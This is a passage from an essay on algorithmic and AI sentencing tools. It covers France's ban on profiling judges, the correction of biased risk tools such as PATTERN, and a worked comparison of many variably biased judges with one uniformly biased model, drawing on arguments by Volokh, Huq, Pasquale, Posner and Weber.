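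Komarla's evaluation measured the quality of the reports, not their success in court. A state committee found only three cases under the law in which a trial court ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. In two, the judges rejected the expert's methods and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. A defendant with good statistics may therefore still need to find such people.

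### France's ban on profiling judges

French law restricts this kind of scrutiny. Article 33 of a 2019 justice reform (Journal officiel, 2019) bans reusing the identity of judges or court staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) reports a maximum sentence of five years in prison and argues that the law violates free expression.

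The trigger was partly SupraLegem, a website that let the public explore differences between judges' decisions. Michaël Benesty, who helped create it, published an analysis of French asylum decisions in 2016 in which some judges rejected almost every claim and others rejected few. But in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a post he wrote as pommedeterresautee, he remembers SupraLegem as a search tool for tax work that was never meant to score judges. According to the post, judges' unions told a government inquiry they feared that litigants would shop for friendly judges and that rankings would put pressure on judges' impartiality. One union disagreed and said that judges should not hide.

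Members of parliament challenged the ban, arguing that better knowledge of judges' habits would make litigants more equal. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the ban, reasoning that parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing courts strategically. The worry is reasonable, because if a website shows that one judge refuses 95% of asylum claims, the only applicants who may find a way to avoid that judge are those with good lawyers.

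The French ban is much wider than it needs to be to prevent judge shopping. Publishing a code number in place of each judge's name would make it harder to shop for a judge and still let researchers measure how much judges differ. The ban covers only the identities of judges and court staff, so researchers can still study whether French courts sentence foreigners more harshly than citizens. But the Beijing study of unusual judges and the New York simulation both sorted decisions by judge, and anyone who did the same with French judgments would risk prosecution.

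The claim that software is easier to examine than people depends partly on how opaque human decisions are. Kleinberg and colleagues trace that opacity mainly to human psychology, but in France some of it comes from a choice by lawmakers. If French courts adopted a risk score, the law would let researchers compare its errors with those of the courts as a whole, but not with those of the individual judges it advised.

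The French government has since considered going further. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) records that in February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group whether the rules on judges' names still suited current conditions. According to an amendment filed in the Assemblée nationale, a 2026 bill would have removed the names of judges and court staff from all published decisions to stop people from profiling them with generative AI. In June the deputies voted to delete the article containing this measure. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Amendement N° 26* that rich private companies could rebuild the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers would lose it.

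### What happened to tools after criticism

Re and Solow-Niederman predict that developers will not deliver promised improvements, because they lose their incentive once courts depend on a tool. The record on correcting bias is mixed, and correction depends largely on whether anybody could force a change.

Australia kept running Robodebt for more than two years after a tribunal member first ruled against it. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so technical difficulty cannot explain the delay. Canada's prison service fits the prediction even better, because it had still not checked whether its risk tools worked for Indigenous prisoners when Jeffrey Ewert's case reached the Supreme Court.

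Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed its tool substantially in response to critics, but it did so before judges began to use it. Critics have the most influence at that stage, while a government is still deciding whether to adopt a tool.

PATTERN, a risk score that helps determine which US federal prisoners can earn earlier release, is the best counterexample. The Justice Department released the score in July 2019. Critics warned that it would disadvantage Black prisoners, and in January 2020 the department removed two of its inputs, age at first arrest or conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The department's own review in 2021 found that PATTERN still overstated the risk of rearrest for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White ones. The department looked for this bias and published it because Congress had required it to retest the score every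 year and publish the results.

These few cases are not a fair sample. People hear about tools that journalists or courts have exposed, and the pressure to fix those is unusually strong. Lists of failures leave out tools whose bias nobody has noticed and tools whose makers quietly corrected it.

Even a quick correction changes only later decisions. If a programmer fixes a sentencing tool that was adding two extra months to sentences, the people it already sentenced still have to serve those months unless somebody reopens their cases. California allows cases to be reopened for racial bias in charging and sentencing, but each prisoner has to bring a claim.

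## Whether one uniform bias is worse than many human ones

When every court uses the same program, any bias in it affects every case until someone fixes it, and the fix then applies to every later case. Judges differ, so a prejudice that only some of them hold harms only some defendants. If the average disparity is the same under both systems, it isn't obvious which is worse.

### A hundred judges and one model

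Suppose a court sentences 1,000 foreigners a year and assigns cases at random to 100 judges with equal caseloads. Twenty of the judges add ten months to any foreigner's sentence, and the other 80 treat foreigners and citizens alike. The court could replace all 100 judges with a model that adds two months to every foreigner's sentence.

| | 100 judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners sentenced too harshly | 200 | 1,000 |
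| Extra months for each of them | 10 | 2 |
| Total extra months | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average gap between foreigners and citizens | 2 months | 2 months |

Which system treats people more equally depends on what equality requires. If nationality should never affect a sentence, the judges do better, because it affects 200 of their sentences a year and 1,000 of the model's. If people who did the same thing should get the same sentence, the model does better, because its sentences for them never differ by more than two months. The judges' sentences can differ by ten months, even when both people are foreigners.

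The judges are clearly worse for the people they harm most. Ten extra months may also do more than five times as much damage as two, since an employer might keep a job open for two months but not for ten. Small additions matter more if sentences of a certain length have further legal consequences. Suppose the state deports any foreigner sentenced to 12 months or more. The model pushes everyone who deserved 10 or 11 months over that line, while the judges push only a fifth of them. For people who deserved between two and nine months, only the harsh judges' additions lead to deportation.

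This assumes that the court knows the size of the model's bias. Suppose instead that it builds the model by copying one judge chosen at random. The model then has an 80% chance of adding nothing and a 20% chance of adding ten months to all 1,000 sentences. The expected total is still 2,000 months a year, but choosing a harsh judge would produce 10,000. Copying the majority's practice would remove the bias, because 80 of the 100 judges add nothing. If 60 of them were harsh, however, copying the majority would add ten months to every foreigner's sentence.

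### Appeals and detection

A foreigner sentenced by a harsh judge has a good chance of a fair appeal, because if three other judges from the same bench hear it, most of them will be unprejudiced about nine times in ten. A sentence of 30 months will look wrong to them if they would have given 20. If the same model hears appeals from its own sentences, it will add the same two months again. Human appeal judges would be of limited help, because they usually leave a sentence alone unless it is clearly too long, and 22 months instead of 20 rarely is.

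Researchers who have only court records would find the overall gap about equally hard to detect in both systems. Suppose sentences for the same crime have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 12 months for reasons unrelated to nationality. The number of cases needed from each group, before a gap typically reaches twice the size of an ordinary chance difference, is about

n = 8 × (12 / gap)²

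For a two-month gap, this gives 288 foreigners and 288 citizens. For the ten-month gap in one harsh judge's sentences, it gives 12 of each, and that judge sentences 12 foreigners in little more than a year. Researchers who tested all 100 judges this way would also flag a few fair ones by chance. In France, publishing such an analysis would break the ban on profiling judges.

Anyone who can run the model can detect the bias much more easily. If the model answers consistently, changing the nationality in a single file will reveal the two-month difference. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that such direct discrimination would generally be easier to prove against an algorithm than against a judge. This is true for people with access to the model. A judge who habitually adds ten months gets a reputation, so defendants and their lawyers may suspect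 that judge long before they can prove anything, but few of them would notice an extra two months that every foreigner gets.

### Pressure for reform

A person given ten extra months has a strong reason to challenge the sentence, and can point to 80 judges who would not have added them. A person given two extra months may find that a lawyer costs more than the complaint is worth. But the 1,000 people harmed by the model all have the same complaint against the same system, so they could sue together, as the British sub-postmasters did.

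If they win, one change to the model saves foreigners 2,000 months a year, whereas persuading one harsh judge to stop saves only 100. But a bench can improve without anyone winning a lawsuit. If one harsh judge retires each year and a fair one takes over, the average gap will fall to one month after ten years, while an unchanged model will still add two.

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* considers this possibility and replies that designers can instruct an algorithm to produce whatever outcomes society wants. This works only if somebody with authority tells the designers to do it. The model is therefore better for foreigners where an outsider can test it and force a correction. Without such an outsider, the disagreements among human judges at least give a few defendants grounds for complaint.

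### Volokh's case for judging by results

The thought experiment compares the model with real judges, not perfect ones. Volokh defends this comparison in *Chief Justice Robots*, arguing that a system's decisions, however it reaches them, need only be as good as those of the average person it would replace.

Volokh proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts would then assess how persuasive each opinion is, without knowing which came from the program. The panel could also assess how wise or compassionate the results seem. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge.

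A panel that reads opinions one at a time would probably miss the two extra months. To address prejudice, Volokh separately proposes that designers screen the training data and make the program ignore details such as race, and that testers run paired tests from time to time. If the program gave different results and could not persuade the testers that the difference was justified, the designers would adjust it.

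The main problem with this approach is that it relies on the average. Two hundred people given ten extra months each count the same as 1,000 people given two, and the average doesn't distinguish a bias that appeal judges would catch from one they would miss. The panel may also share the bias. If its members think foreigners deserve longer sentences, they will find the model's explanation persuasive.

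Volokh recognises part of the problem. One program may decide far more cases than any judge, so a hidden flaw does more damage. For example, if certain words in a brief swayed the program, every litigant who learned of them could exploit them. But Volokh points out that judges often share errors too, because they tend to have similar backgrounds and education. This is a strong reply, because if all 100 judges added two months to every foreigner's sentence, appealing to other judges would not help, and human judges would lose most of their advantages over the model.

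Re and Solow-Niederman expect the companies that sell AI judges to publicise human judges' faults, which could reduce confidence in the courts as a whole. But Volokh thinks publicising the biases of both human and AI judges is beneficial on balance, despite its drawbacks. That seems right as long as critics can examine the software as freely as its sellers criticise human judges.

### Whether there is a right to a human decision

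Someone who gets two extra months from the model might demand that a person decide the case instead. European data-protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq concludes that none of the usual justifications for such a right supports it in general.

The first justification is accuracy. Huq replies that machines often make fewer mistakes than people when there is enough past data to predict from. A human who reviews the machine's decisions will correct some errors and add others, and studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

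A second justification is that people should be able to give their side of the story. In an example Huq discusses, an automated background check wrongly marked Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, as ineligible for housing assistance, and a conscientious official found the mistake. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but argues that a right to human review would also help people whom the machine had correctly refused. It would probably help the wealthy and well informed most, because they are more likely to appeal. In the thought experiment, a foreigner with a good lawyer might have the two months removed, while a poorer foreigner served them.

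Others argue that a human decision respects a person's dignity. Huq answers that a hurried official may dislike the person in front of them, perhaps out of prejudice, and that some people would rather be assessed by an impersonal machine than by a powerful stranger.

The evidence closest to the thought experiment comes from the US sentencing guidelines. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. Huq adds that some studies found racial disparities grew too. Giving judges more freedom may therefore increase both the average racial gap and the variation between judges, which would make human judges worse than the thought experiment assumes. But studies that compare people who committed the same crime can miss unfairness in how the guidelines treated that crime, such as how harshly they punished crack cocaine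 offenses.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which is broader than calibration in the statistical sense. The tool would have to avoid relying on flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance, though Huq leaves the details for later work. Under such a right, the foreigner's complaint would lead to a better model for everyone. Correcting sentences one at a time could delay that improvement by making the model seem tolerable.

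But someone has to discover that the model is faulty. Huq recommends audits and accepts that individual reviews might help reveal wider problems. Without an audit, the only warning may come from a person who looks into one strange case. Huq also excludes decisions with a moral component, for which machines are currently unsuitable. A criminal sentence depends partly on what the offender deserves, so Huq's argument supports automated bail predictions much better than the model in the thought experiment.

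### Rule by persons

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, objects to judging automated law only by its results. Pasquale argues that a particular person must be responsible for each legal judgment and explain it in ordinary language, or nobody can hold the system to account. Pasquale writes mainly about civil law, but the argument also applies to sentencing.

Pasquale gives the example of a camera that photographs a car at a red light and takes the fine straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. Supporters of automation might call this the rule of law in its purest form, because no official's prejudice affects the fine. Pasquale replies that the camera only moves responsibility from judges to its programmers, whom the driver can't question and who don't have to give reasons. Companies that sell legal software to the public often add terms that limit their liability,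 which can end lawsuits that would have shown others where the software fails.

This identifies a real advantage of the 100 judges. A named judge imposes each harsh sentence and must give reasons that a higher court can reject. No single person chose the model's two months, and a programmer could truthfully say that the figure came from the data.

However, a judge's written reasons can leave out the real cause of a decision, as they did in the war-crimes experiment. Each of the 20 harsh judges could cite the seriousness of the crime without mentioning nationality.

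Pasquale wants software to assist lawyers instead of replacing them, but that might not preserve responsibility either. If the 100 judges stay and sign sentences that the model drafts, every sentence will have a responsible person's name on it, but every foreigner will still get the two months. The law professor Thomas Smith describes how this could happen even if the advice is good. His abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) argues that following better advice is often rational each time. But if judges do so throughout their careers, and have to justify only their departures, they may lose the abilities they need to control the machine. Pasquale's principle would then require judges to give their own reasons for agreeing with the model as well as for disagreeing.

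### Whether judges should depart from the rules

In Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's experiments, language models followed legal rules more closely than judges did. Posner suggested in an April 2026 lecture that this consistency may be a weakness, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and Posner asked whether the audience would want them as judges. Human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to social and political pressure, which would be hard to reproduce in software.

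Posner also wants a person to decide close cases "so we can argue about it." People can argue about a model's decision too, but a judge can join the argument and may decide the next case differently. However, Volokh has the impression that most judges decline to answer questions about why they decided particular cases, so their critics usually have only the written opinion, as they would with a model.

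Some cases may require discretion. Eric Alston and William Lehr argue in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) that computation cannot replace judgment when the law rests on values that people dispute and revise. For example, a new technology can create facts that the legislature never imagined, or a standard may leave open whether a case meets it. If so, somebody has to make a moral choice, and training a model on older choices would entrench values that people are still arguing about.

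Discretion also allows prejudice to affect sentences. The 20 harsh judges can add ten months only because the law permits a range of sentences, and the guidelines evidence suggests that a wider range can be harmful. A judge who shortens a sentence out of sympathy for a sick parent and one who lengthens it out of dislike for foreigners use the same discretion. Posner's suggestion therefore requires a way to tell valuable departures from prejudiced ones.

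A partial solution is to require judges to give reasons for every departure from a rule, and to publish how often each judge departs in favour of each group. Suppose a judge shortens the sentences of 30% of citizens who have a sick parent but 10% of foreigners who have one. The reasons might look sound in every case, but the pattern would still need explaining. This would deter prejudice to some extent, but it could also deter judges who have good reasons to depart from a rule and don't want to defend themselves each time.

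### When the law itself is unjust

Applying a rule consistently is much less appealing if the rule is bad. Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, asks what would happen if software could predict the law's answer to every question. Some enthusiasts call this the legal singularity and look forward to it because nobody would have to guess what the law requires.

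Weber thinks they have confused two reasons for wanting predictable law. The practical reason is that people can plan their lives if they know what courts will do. The other is that rules limit arbitrary power, which requires people to be able to understand the rules, demand reasons for them and contest them. A dictator who regularly published a list of personal whims and enforced every one would make the law completely predictable without limiting arbitrary power at all. Weber also worries that software trained on the existing legal system would entrench its inequalities.

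The model in the thought experiment has the same defect as the dictator's list. A lawyer could warn every foreign client to expect two extra months, but the warning would give the clients no reason to accept the extra months.

Weber's argument is strongest against the software Weber imagines, a black box that people can consult but not understand, and weaker against automation in general. A published formula with a line reading "foreigner: add two months" would be easier to understand and contest than the private habits of 20 judges, which are also arbitrary and, unlike the formula, unpredictable.

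Suppose, though, that the two months come from a statute requiring longer sentences for foreigners, and the model applies it. If 30 of the 100 judges found excuses to ignore the statute, the average penalty would fall from 2 months to 1.4. Replacing them with the model would restore the full penalty for every foreigner. Sentencing would then follow the law more closely and treat foreigners more equally with one another, but it would also be more unjust. If the statute instead banned discrimination and 30 judges ignored it, replacing them would do a great deal of good. Whether consistent enforcement is desirable therefore depends partly on how just the law is.

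According to an old argument, strict enforcement is the quickest way to get rid of a bad law, because the people who suffer from it will demand its repeal. On this view, the 30 lenient judges help the statute survive by making it more bearable. The argument works best when the people who suffer have political power. Foreigners usually can't vote in national elections, so strict enforcement might lengthen their sentences for years without producing any demand for repeal that legislators would notice.

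Judges who openly refuse to apply the statute can do more to challenge it than those who quietly evade it. A judge who writes that it is unjust or unconstitutional gives critics a public argument and a higher court something to decide. A court could add other evidence by running every foreigner's case through the software twice, with and without the statute, and publishing in each judgment how much extra time the statute imposed. But a legislature that wanted longer sentences for foreigners would have little reason to order this calculation.
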